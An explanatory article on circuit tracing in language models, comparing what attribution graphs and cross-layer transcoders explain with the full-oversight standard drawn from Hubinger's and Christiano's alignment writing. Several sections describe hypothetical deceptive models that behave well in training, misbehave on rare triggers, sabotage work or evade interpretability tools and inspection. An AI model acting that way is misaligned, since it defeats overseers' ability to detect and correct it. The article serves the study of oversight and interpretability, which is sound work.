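# How much of a language model's computation circuit tracing explains, compared with what full oversight would require

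## What is circuit tracing, and why ask how much it covers?

Circuit tracing is a method for working out which internal steps led a language model to a particular output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the computations inside a neural network in terms a person can follow. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the method on 27 March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it on "18L", a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight production model.

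Circuit tracing is used to investigate how a model produces an answer. For example, given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". It might work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues' graph for this prompt contained both a route through Texas and a shortcut. When they suppressed the model's internal signals for Texas and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

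Both models now belong to an earlier generation, and Anthropic has released several successors to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues already called it a "then-frontier" model in a 2025 joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. They also describe replications on small open models such as Gemma-2-2B, where researchers again found a Texas step between Dallas and Austin. The published figures on circuit tracing therefore come from 2025 tools applied to older models.

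### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

All of these models are transformers, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words, fragments of words or special characters) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own vector, which is updated as it passes through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself; each layer reads from it and adds a result back in. The vector at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary,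 and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Two kinds of layer alternate along the way. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the output of one head at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector at position $j$. The attention pattern $A_{ij}$ gives the weight with which position $i$ reads from position $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which training has fixed, determine what the head copies from there and in what form it adds the copy to the stream. Where the head reads and what it copies are therefore separate matters. The head works out $A$ in a calculation of its own, by comparing the vectors at the two positions, and that calculation holds the reason why it reads from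 one word and not another.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes the sum through a non-linear function, and adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. In the Dallas prompt, attention heads can carry information about Dallas forward to the last word, and neurons can turn information about a city into information about its state.

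In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied only models with at most two layers and no MLPs, partly because they had much less success understanding MLPs. Circuit tracing instead replaces the MLPs with more readable parts and takes the attention pattern on each prompt as given. The resulting graph can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the first word.

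### Neurons, features and superposition

Each neuron in an MLP layer applies a non-linear function that singles out that neuron's axis, which makes neurons look like the natural unit for explaining the layer. The residual stream has no preferred axes. One could rotate it and adjust every layer to match without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. In some vision networks, researchers have found neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call neurons like this polysemantic.

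The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons and so spreads each one over many neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to show that if there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron.

A network can still work when it represents more features than a layer has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. If two features with directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ are present at strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, the activity is $a_1W_1 + a_2W_2$. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but if the angles may be slightly off, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$. The drawback is interference,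 because an active feature makes every overlapping feature look slightly active too. When features are sparse, so that each occurs on few inputs, overlapping features are seldom active together, and the benefit of representing more features outweighs the interference.

They demonstrated this by training a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were all dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on each of the other two. The network's non-linear function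 then sets the negative readings to zero, but the 0.31 readings remain as noise that the network must tolerate or filter out.

*Toy Models of Superposition* used small networks and synthetic data, and it describes how much carries over to real models as very unclear. It also does not settle on a definition of "feature". It hesitates to define a feature as a property of the input that humans understand, because a network might rely on a concept that no human has yet recognised. Its working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which the paper acknowledges is slightly circular.

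In circuit tracing, features are the units of a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues train this second model to reproduce the outputs of all the original model's MLP layers while keeping only a few of its own units active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the original model's activity and tends to respond to one recognisable concept, which researchers label by reading the texts on which the feature is active. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers to build a "replacement model", from which they draw the attribution graph for a prompt. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". This affects any measure of coverage, because a graph can only explain a computation in terms of concepts that the transcoder has isolated and that a person can name.

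### An overseer with help from the model

The demand for something much more complete than this comes from older work on supervising AI systems whose output is too complicated for a person to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which a human expert $H$ splits a task into subquestions, gives these to several copies of the current model $X$, and combines the answers. $X$ learns to predict what this team, written $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$, would answer. At the start $X$ answers at random and the human does everything. Once $X$ can handle simple questions, the human can use it to answer slightly harder ones, $X$ learns from those answers, and the process repeats. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (OpenAI, 2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A human could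 split this task into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the interaction between the two, and keep splitting until a subquestion is whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on only five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph of 64 vertices, and used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human. The model learned these tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. They said the experiments gave no evidence about whether humans can break up messy real-world tasks in the same way.

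In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a human who answers questions with access to a model $M$. In several of the proposals, this amplified overseer also examines $M$, or its successor, for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. In one variant the overseer inspects the model each time the training target changes, and in another its verdict is part of the training signal. The appeal is that the overseer becomes more capable as the model does. Hubinger argues that when the model is trained to imitate the overseer's answers, the overseer is always at least as strong as whatever the model learned to imitate.

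An overseer of this kind could not rely on watching outputs, because it can try only some inputs. A deceptive model, one that behaves well in training because it is being trained and would act differently later, would produce good outputs on exactly those inputs. So the overseer needs tools for looking inside the model. Hubinger thought the model might end up stronger than its overseer, and that even a weaker model might hide its deception, depending on the overseer's transparency tools. The full-oversight standard that developed from such proposals requires an overseer who can judge everything in a model's cognition that affects whether it will behave acceptably on any input.

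Anthropic's researchers did not present circuit tracing as a tool that meets this standard. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that it might one day support audits for deception or covert goals, but they warned against exaggerating its readiness, since there was a significant chance that it would miss the computation that mattered. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method would find such a mechanism 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%. A partial tool can still make very valuable discoveries, but the value of finding nothing depends almost entirely on how much the tool covers.

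### Three meanings of "coverage"

The word "coverage" can refer to three quantities that are easy to run together.

Prompt coverage is the share of prompts for which circuit tracing gives an explanation that satisfies the researchers. Lindsey and colleagues estimated it at about a quarter. This share depends on the researchers' judgement and on which prompts people chose to try.

Coverage of a computation is the share of the model's work on one prompt that a graph traces through readable features, as opposed to error nodes, which stand in for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Researchers can calculate this share by formula, which makes it look firmer than a researcher's judgement that an explanation is satisfying, but it measures the features' influence rather than how well anyone understands the computation. Lindsey and colleagues note that many active features are "boring". On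 an addition problem, for instance, many only register that the text is about numbers or raise the probability of outputting some number. These features influence the output but don't explain how the model arrived at the right sum.

Coverage of inputs is the share of all the texts a model could receive for which anyone knows anything about the model's inner workings. Lindsey and colleagues, in the joint report, compare attribution graphs to "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39 but does not directly show how it computes $x + y$. Graphing inputs one at a time cannot cover a noticeable share of them, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different texts of ten tokens. Substantial coverage therefore requires an argument that the mechanism in one graph also operates on other inputs.

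Multiplying the share of prompts a method explains by the share of computation it explains on each one does not give the share of the model's computation it explains. Suppose a method explains a quarter of prompts and half of the computation on each. The quarter is a fraction of the prompts that some researchers tried, and the half is a fraction of the influence inside a single graph, so their product, an eighth, is not a fraction of anything. The two shares are also not independent, so multiplying them would count the same gap twice. According to the joint report, error nodes are in many cases so prevalent that they block the tracing of the important circuits, so a low share of computation explained is one reason a prompt ends up among the failures.

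Coverage of inputs cannot be included in the product until someone decides how to weight the inputs, whether equally or by how often users are likely to send them. Even a sensible weighting would not give the overseer the figure it needs. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one rare phrase, the overseer could fully understand the model on 99.9% of ordinary traffic and still miss all of the misbehavior.

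## What would an overseer need in order to judge all of a model's cognition?

Evan Hubinger's forum post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) concerns models that perform well throughout training but would behave "unacceptably" on some input once in use. For example, a model might misbehave only when a prompt contains one rare phrase. The post sets out what an overseer would need to rule such inputs out.

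Under Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour, people could be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard problem much harder. Making an honest mistake or failing to do anything interesting is acceptable, but deceiving people or resisting correction might not be. An overseer therefore does not need to foresee every error a model will make. She has to rule out a much smaller class of behaviour, but on every input, including those nobody has thought of.

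### Training a model against descriptions of bad inputs

The simplest remedy is to penalise unacceptable behaviour as well as poor performance during training. Hubinger expects any safe system to include such a penalty, but he thinks it is too weak on its own. The penalty guarantees acceptable behaviour only on average, and only while the inputs resemble those in training. A model that plans internally may also come to pursue a different objective from the one that training rewards, and a deceptive model would behave well to avoid the penalty.

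Adversarial training goes further by using a second system, the adversary, to search for inputs on which the model misbehaves, then penalising the model for what the adversary finds. But the adversary cannot construct every input that might turn up later, and a deceptive model could wait for one of those before misbehaving, such as an input containing the factors of a large number that nobody has yet factored. Christiano proposed requiring the adversary only to describe a situation, for example "an input that contains X". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input.

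In his version, $M$ is the model and the overseer is $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, a human who can consult $M$. A pseudo-input $\alpha$ is a condition that an input $x$ either meets or fails to meet, and the worst such condition gives an estimate of the risk in deployment:

$$P(M \text{ is unacceptable}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha(x)) \cdot P\big(M(x) \text{ is unacceptable} \mid \alpha(x)\big)$$

The risk from inputs of a given description is how often they arise after release multiplied by how likely $M$ is to behave unacceptably on them. If one input in 1,000 mentions a certain company, and $M$ would sabotage the work on half of those, the risk from such inputs is 0.0005 per input. $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ estimates both factors, and training penalises $M$ according to the result. In Hubinger's 2020 overview, the proposals that make the overseer's verdict part of the training signal use this kind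 of penalty.

The overseer may have no example of the input to run $M$ on, so she has to estimate the second factor from what she can learn about $M$'s internals.

The scheme is also partly circular, since the overseer relies on the model she is checking. Hubinger proposes relying instead on an earlier version that people already trust. Suppose a model needs at least $r$ training steps before it can fool the overseer. An overseer who consults the version from step $i$ can then inspect every version up to step $i + r - 1$, find where unacceptable behaviour entered, and restart training from just before it. Better oversight increases $r$, so she can inspect more versions this way.

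### Why an unexplained part blocks approval

Even a well-intentioned overseer, $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, must meet several conditions. When it puts the chance of unacceptable behaviour below some threshold $\varepsilon$, the true chance must also be below $\varepsilon$. When the true chance is above $\varepsilon$, there must be some pseudo-input that would convince $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ of this, and the adversary must be able to find it without great difficulty. Training must also be able to reach at least one model that $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ can confidently place below $\varepsilon$.

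Hubinger thinks the overseer has an advantage over a deceptive model that tries to persuade her it is harmless, because nobody has to convince her that $M$ is dangerous. She should be "highly uncertain by default" and remain so unless $M$ is highly transparent. She dismisses a pseudo-input only if she knows that she would have detected any unacceptable behaviour. If $M$ is opaque, the adversary's task is therefore easy, since it can propose any failure that the readable parts of the model do not rule out.

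Under this rule, every unexplained part of a model is a reason to withhold approval, and the harm that part could hide matters more than its size. Suppose an overseer understands nine tenths of a model's machinery and finds nothing wrong there. If the remaining tenth is big enough to hold a mechanism that responds to a rare cue, the adversary can propose that mechanism, and the overseer has no grounds for assigning it a probability near zero.

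The same caution makes approval very hard to give, because an overseer will refuse a model unless she is nearly certain it is acceptable. Today this rule would reject every large language model, because nobody can fully explain one. Hubinger therefore thinks the most critical condition is that some model be both competitive and verifiably acceptable, and he concludes that transparency is the core problem. He expects the scheme mostly to work if a model can become transparent enough for $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ to verify it without becoming much worse or much harder to find, and he gives the scheme little chance if no method can achieve this.

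### Knowing more about a model than it knows itself

Hubinger's standard for sufficient transparency is that $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ must know more about $M$ than $M$ does. He derives this from ascription universality, which Christiano defined in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019).

Christiano wanted to know whether some kinds of reasoning work even though no team of humans, however large, could understand them. He compares a question-answering system $A$, such as a team of people with AI assistance, with a computation $C$, such as a neural network. $A$'s beliefs are the answers it gives. $C$ may not answer questions, so he allows every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, an observer could watch a chess program's moves, assume that it is trying to win, and infer that it "believes" a pawn is worth three tempi. Belief in this sense requires no mind, and a commenter on the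 post suggested that a sorting algorithm believes that 5 is less than 6.

$A$ epistemically dominates $C$ if an onlooker who knows about both would always side with $A$. Let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the onlooker's expectations, $\mathbb{E}^1$ for $A$'s and $\mathbb{E}^2$ for $C$'s. For every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs, dominance requires that

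$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

Suppose $C$ has designed a computer, and $X$ is 1 if the design contains a backdoor for attackers and 0 if not. The onlooker learns that $A$ puts the chance of a backdoor at 1% and that $C$'s beliefs put it at 90%. If $A$ dominates $C$, she still puts it at 1%, which makes sense only if $A$ has already accounted for whatever led $C$ to 90%. A family of overseers, one for each computation, is ascription universal if each overseer dominates its computation. In Christiano's version of the example, $C$ proposes a design with a backdoor that would work, so a universal overseer knows about it.

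Christiano argues that $A$ cannot ignore the parts of $C$ it doesn't understand if those parts have a good track record. Suppose $C$ searches for a program that labels a set of known images correctly, then runs that program on a new image. The program's success on the known images is evidence that its internal judgements are sound, such as a judgement that the new image contains a curve typical of dogs. To dominate $C$, $A$ has to understand what those judgements imply about the new image.

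The task gets harder when the computation works in unfamiliar terms. Christiano imagines a program that predicts events in a room by simulating every atom in it, including those of two people, Alice and Bob. An observer could attribute many beliefs about Alice and Bob to this program, although it has no variable for either of them. To match those beliefs, $A$ would have to find a "bridging" hypothesis that connects arrangements of atoms with facts about people. Researchers who label a transcoder's features have a smaller version of the same task, because they have to connect numbers with things people have words for.

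Christiano calls the definition preliminary. It depends on who is judging, because a universal $A$ must know every fact the onlooker knows. A reader pointed out that this would include a random number the onlooker has just made up. One practical candidate combines interpretability tools with HCH, an imagined tree of humans who can each consult others further down. The tools would show the humans what $C$ is thinking and relate its behaviour to the data that shaped it. Christiano considered none of the practical candidates plausibly universal without further mechanisms.

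Informed oversight is a closely related problem about judging single actions. The overseer has to work out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is. Otherwise she may reward an action that only looks good to her, such as installing a computer with a backdoor. The LessWrong encyclopedia entry on *informed oversight* considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its action, so that she can use all the information the agent has. This works only if she understands something about the agent's mental architecture, and interpretability researchers are trying to provide that understanding for neural networks.

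Hubinger's 2019 post weakens Christiano's condition by requiring $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ to be better informed than $M$ only on questions that bear on oversight, rather than on every question. These are mostly questions about the internal structure of $M$, so $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ must know more about $M$ than $M$ does. If $M$ had private knowledge of its own workings, it could exploit a blind spot that the overseer did not know she had. However, the condition only compares what $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ and $M$ believe, and does not describe what a model that satisfied it would look like inside. Hubinger acknowledges this and turns to the kinds of information that transparency tools would have to provide.

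### Four things to find out about a model

One requirement is access to $M$'s model of the world. The overseer needs to know which facts influence an output, including facts the output doesn't mention. For example, a model that recommends a firewall setting may internally represent that the setting leaves one entrance open, without mentioning this in its recommendation.

She also needs to know which factors most affect $M$'s decisions. If $M$ behaves acceptably only when some condition holds, she has to find that out. Testing may never show it, since the condition may hold in every test.

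For inputs that nobody can construct, Hubinger asks only for a broad understanding of what $M$ would do. Finally, if $M$ searches over possible strategies, the overseer should be able to find out $M$'s objective, meaning the criterion it uses to choose among them.

An overseer has to verify that the model will stay acceptable in whatever situation it meets, so establishing these things for its present state of mind would not be enough. Hubinger describes a model that does not deceive anyone now, but would start if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. An overseer could correctly find no trace of deception in this model and still be wrong to approve it. A similar problem arises with a model that itself learns or searches for new policies, because its objective may be harmless while the resulting policy is not.

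A commenter on *Transparency Trichotomy*, a later post that compares ways of making models transparent, raised an objection that applies to any list of this kind: nobody knows what kind of understanding would be enough to rule out bad behaviour. The commenter points out that researchers can recognise low-level features as filters of a certain kind, but would probably not notice if those filters were wired together into a search algorithm. The post's author largely agreed. This is a serious difficulty for the demand about objectives, which presupposes that an overseer can recognise a search from its parts.

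### Best-case and worst-case transparency

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) arranges the problems that transparency research would have to solve roughly by difficulty. It distinguishes best-case transparency, which means understanding some chosen piece of a model well, from worst-case transparency, which means being able to answer questions about the entire model. For example, researchers have worked out what induction heads do, which is to continue a repeated pattern by completing "A B … A" with "B". This is best-case transparency. Determining whether a model contains a plan to deceive its developers anywhere would require worst-case transparency.

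A best-case question asks whether a given component takes part in deception, and a worst-case question asks whether any component does. One clear example is enough to answer yes to the worst-case question, but answering no requires accounting for every component and for what the components do in combination. Safety mostly requires being able to answer no, which Hubinger phrases as "no part of the model is dangerous". The closest work he could cite in 2022 found where a GPT model stores particular facts, but only facts that researchers could already elicit with a suitable input.

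One commenter on the tech tree found the names confusing and suggested "partial" and "comprehensive" transparency, which are clearer because "best-case" suggests good luck, when the issue is how much of the model an explanation covers. The same commenter expected comprehensive transparency to require a fundamentally different approach, with partial understanding helping only somewhat. Hubinger thinks researchers could get there by understanding more and more pieces until they understand the whole model and can check the property directly, though he doubts this is the easiest path. If he is right, each better circuit-tracing graph is a step towards comprehensive transparency, but if the commenter is right, the graphs could improve for years without getting much closer to it.

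### Results that survive training and deception

A tool may give correct answers about a model until someone uses those answers to change the model. Hubinger gives the example of a tool that correctly reports that a model cares about gold coins. If developers then add a training penalty whenever the tool reports this, the model may stop caring about gold coins, or it may keep caring in a form that the tool misses. He calls a tool robust to training if only the first can happen. He also proposed an experiment using a numerical measure associated with attention heads that mainly copy tokens. Researchers could train a small model until every head counted as a copying head by that measure, then check whether the model relied on copying alone or also did other computation that the measure missed.

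A deceptive model may itself try to evade inspection, and Hubinger suspects it could do this with little knowledge of the tool. It could adopt a policy of rarely thinking about deception, or commit to behaving well until something very strange happens and only then reconsider. He compares this with people learning to think in ways that trick a lie detector. The training process can also act as an adversary. It has direct access to the model's internals and more computing power than the model, but it makes simple local changes, so he guesses that it would be easier to withstand than a deceptive model of human-level intelligence or beyond.

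These distinctions give the tree its eight levels.

| Level | What people could do if they reached it |
|---|---|
| 1. Best-case inspection | Understand most of the main parts of a trained model |
| 2. Best-case training process | Explain how and why those parts developed |
| 3. Best-case, robust to training | Train a part to have a property and trust the tool's report that it does |
| 4. Worst-case inspection, non-deceptive models | Tell whether a property exists anywhere in a model that is not evading the tool |
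| 5. Worst-case training process, non-deceptive models | Explain what in training caused such a property |
| 6. Worst-case, robust to training, non-deceptive models | Reliably prevent a model from thinking in a given way, provided it never becomes deceptive |
| 7. Worst-case training process, deceptive models | Detect deception as it develops, even if the model tries to hide it |
| 8. Worst-case, robust to training, deceptive models | Train deception away and know that it has gone |

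Circuit tracing belongs at Hubinger's first level because it explains selected computations in a fully trained model. He thought this level was the most tractable and that every level above it depended on it. But he thought it would be of little direct use against deception, which might lie in parts of the model that nobody had understood, or in interactions between parts that people had understood only separately.

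Tools at the middle levels work only on non-deceptive models, so their results are reliable only if the model is in fact non-deceptive, which the tools cannot establish. Hubinger still thinks solving alignment starts to look within reach at the sixth level, because developers might use tools at that level to remove some precondition of deception before any deception arises.

### Where the demand is less than total

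The standard requires an overseer to answer only the questions relevant to oversight, not to understand everything a model does. Hubinger's 2019 post excludes conditions that $M$ has no knowledge of and no way to test for, because they cannot trigger misbehaviour. The overseer may also be quite uncertain about how often most kinds of input will occur, as long as the combined estimate of risk can still fall below the threshold. At the tech tree's fourth level, the answers need only be right for models that ordinary training would produce, and developers may restrict the architecture to make those models easier to read, as long as the models stay competitive.

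The largest exemption is for parts of a model that favour no particular set of values. Hubinger conjectures, without claiming to know, that the most competitive models are coherent optimisers, which can be separated into a model of the world, a search procedure and an objective. If so, the overseer would have to confirm that the objective is good, but would only need to verify that the other two parts are value-neutral, perhaps by measuring how far an action favours one set of values over others. The overseer could then accept a large store of facts about chemistry or geography without tracing how the model uses each one.

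The exemption applies only if the separation is real, so the overseer has to know that the part labeled "world model" contains the whole world model and no objectives. *Transparency Trichotomy* gives two reasons for doubt. The game-playing system MuZero has a component called the "value net", but nothing in its training guarantees that this network computes only the value of a position. And in an electronic circuit that a researcher evolved by computer, one logic gate was not connected to the rest, yet the circuit failed without it because the design exploited physical interactions that nobody had foreseen. To show that a part is neutral, an overseer needs to know how it interacts with everything else, so much of the original requirement remains.

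### The demands as tests

A method meets the full-oversight standard for a model $M$ if an overseer using it can pass all of these tests. Researchers could run several of the tests by planting the relevant property in a model and seeing whether the overseer finds it.

1. If $M$ uses a fact that its output does not mention, and the fact bears on whether the output is acceptable, the overseer can discover that $M$ knows it.
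2. If $M$ behaves acceptably only while some condition holds, the overseer can identify the condition.
3. Given a description of a situation that nobody can construct as an input, the overseer can say broadly what $M$ would do in it.
4. If $M$ searches over possible actions or plans, the overseer can state the criterion by which it chooses.
5. Given a property such as a plan to deceive, the overseer can say correctly whether it exists anywhere in $M$, and her "no" is as reliable as her "yes".
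6. The overseer can tell which parts of $M$ she has not explained, and can show that none of them could produce unacceptable behaviour.
7. When the overseer puts the chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment below a threshold, the true chance is below it.
8. Her verdict still holds when $M$ has more time to think, or learns more about its situation, than it had when she inspected it.
9. If developers train $M$ until the method no longer detects a property, $M$ no longer has the property.
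10. If $M$ knows that people will inspect it and tries to mislead them, the overseer still passes every other test.
11. At least one model for which she passes the other tests performs about as well as models that nobody can inspect, and is not much harder to train.

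## How is an attribution graph made?

In one demonstration of the method, Ameisen and colleagues gave 18L, their 18-layer research model, the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". They had invented the organisation, so the model could hardly have memorised the answer and must have put the letters together from the words in the prompt. An attribution graph is a hypothesis about how it did so. To make one, researchers train a transcoder once per model, then build, prune, label and test a graph for each prompt.

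### Where the approach comes from

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda worked out the core of the method on small models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). They wanted to trace how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it. The usual estimate multiplies the earlier feature's activity by the rate at which the later feature responds to it. But the effect passes through many neurons whose responses depend on the text, so an estimate made on one text holds only for that text. It might show that a feature for Polish surnames switched on a later feature in one sentence, but not whether English surnames would do the same in another.

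They therefore trained a transcoder, a wider network with few active units, to imitate the MLP layer. Each of its features has an encoder vector $e$, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the layer's input, and a decoder vector $d$, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activity $z$. The contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same position in the text, is then

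$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ changes from text to text. The product in brackets measures how well the direction feature $i$ writes lines up with the direction feature $j$ reads, and it stays fixed once training ends. If the product is 0.5 and feature $i$ has an activity of 4, it contributes 2 to feature $j$.

Dunefsky and colleagues also checked whether people could interpret these features. They examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that reconstructs a layer's activity instead of imitating what the layer does, without knowing which tool each feature came from. They found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's. The sample was small and came from one layer of a model with 410 million parameters, but there was no sign that imitating a computation made the features harder to interpret.

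Ameisen and colleagues kept this way of calculating contributions, but they let each feature write to many layers, added error nodes for what the transcoder misses, and changed how they reduce the graph to a readable size.

### Training the cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder has a set of features for each layer of the original model. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activities of that layer's features are

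$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is one feature's encoder vector, so the multiplication gives one number per feature, its preactivation. JumpReLU sets the number to zero if it falls below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With a threshold of 1, a preactivation of 0.8 becomes 0, while 1.7 stays 1.7. The threshold helps filter out the small false readings that superposition produces when features overlap.

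The transcoder then estimates the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$, which is $y^{\ell}$ in the original model:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The estimate is the sum of what the active features at layer $\ell$ and every earlier layer write to layer $\ell$. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so in a model with 18 MLP layers, a feature that reads at layer 3 has 16 decoder vectors.

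Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss measures how far the estimates are from the original outputs, summed over the $L$ layers:

$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\big\|^2$$

The sparsity loss charges for every active feature, where $N$ is the number of features per layer:

$$L_{\mathrm{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

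The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the loss comes close to counting the active features. If $c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ is 1, a feature with an activity of 1 adds 0.76 to the sum, and one with an activity of 6 adds just under 1. Six features with an activity of 1 add about 4.6, so the loss favors using one strong feature over six weak ones. The term $\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ is the combined length of all the feature's decoder vectors. Without it, training could lower the loss by shrinking every activity and lengthening the decoder vectors to match, which would not make anything sparser. The constant $c$ controls how quickly the function levels off, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

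Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an average of at most a few hundred active features per token, because graphs seemed readable in that range. Their largest transcoder for 18L had 10 million features, averaged 88 active per token, and was trained on about 3 billion tokens. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, averaged 235 active per token, and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. They estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for an open model with 2 billion parameters would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours.

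Neither loss rewards features that people can understand. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce such features, and usually find that it does. The losses also don't penalize the transcoder for computing an MLP's output differently from the original model, as long as the output is close.

A cross-layer transcoder makes the graphs shorter because its features can write to many layers. Language models often repeat a piece of information in successive layers, perhaps because the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer and would otherwise drown out earlier contributions. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", it produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features at layer 1. The shorter chain is easier to follow, but it differs from the sequence of steps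 in the original model.

Other researchers have changed only this part of the method. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) limits the number of active features, allocates that number across layers, and reports better graph scores than three alternatives, including JumpReLU. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces circuits in Qwen-3, a family of open models, using per-layer transcoders, which take less compute to train.

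### Replacing the MLP layers

When researchers run the replacement model, the attention layers still calculate their own attention patterns. Errors build up because a poor estimate at one layer changes the input to the next, and the transcoder was not trained on such inputs.

With the largest transcoder for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set included only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest predictions. The match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, but a replacement model that matches the original on half of these prompts cannot fully account for the original by itself.

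For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that matches the original exactly on that prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record three things.

1. They record the attention patterns and use them as fixed numbers instead of letting the attention heads calculate them again.
2. They do the same with the normalisation denominators. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, dividing by a number that depends on the stream's size, and the local model divides by the recorded number instead.
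3. At every layer and position, they record the difference between the original MLP output and the transcoder's estimate, $\varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, and add this error to the estimate.

The local model's MLP output is therefore $\hat{y}^{\ell} + \varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell}$, the original output. Both models start from the same token vectors, so the first layer receives the same input in both and, after the correction, gives the same output. The same is then true of each later layer, so the final probabilities also match. The match holds only for this prompt, because the recorded patterns and errors would be wrong for any other text.

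This match would occur however bad the transcoder was. If a transcoder had no features, its estimate would always be zero and the error would equal the whole MLP output, so the local model would still reproduce the original exactly without explaining anything. An exact match therefore shows that the local model was assembled correctly, but gives no evidence that the features do what the original model does.

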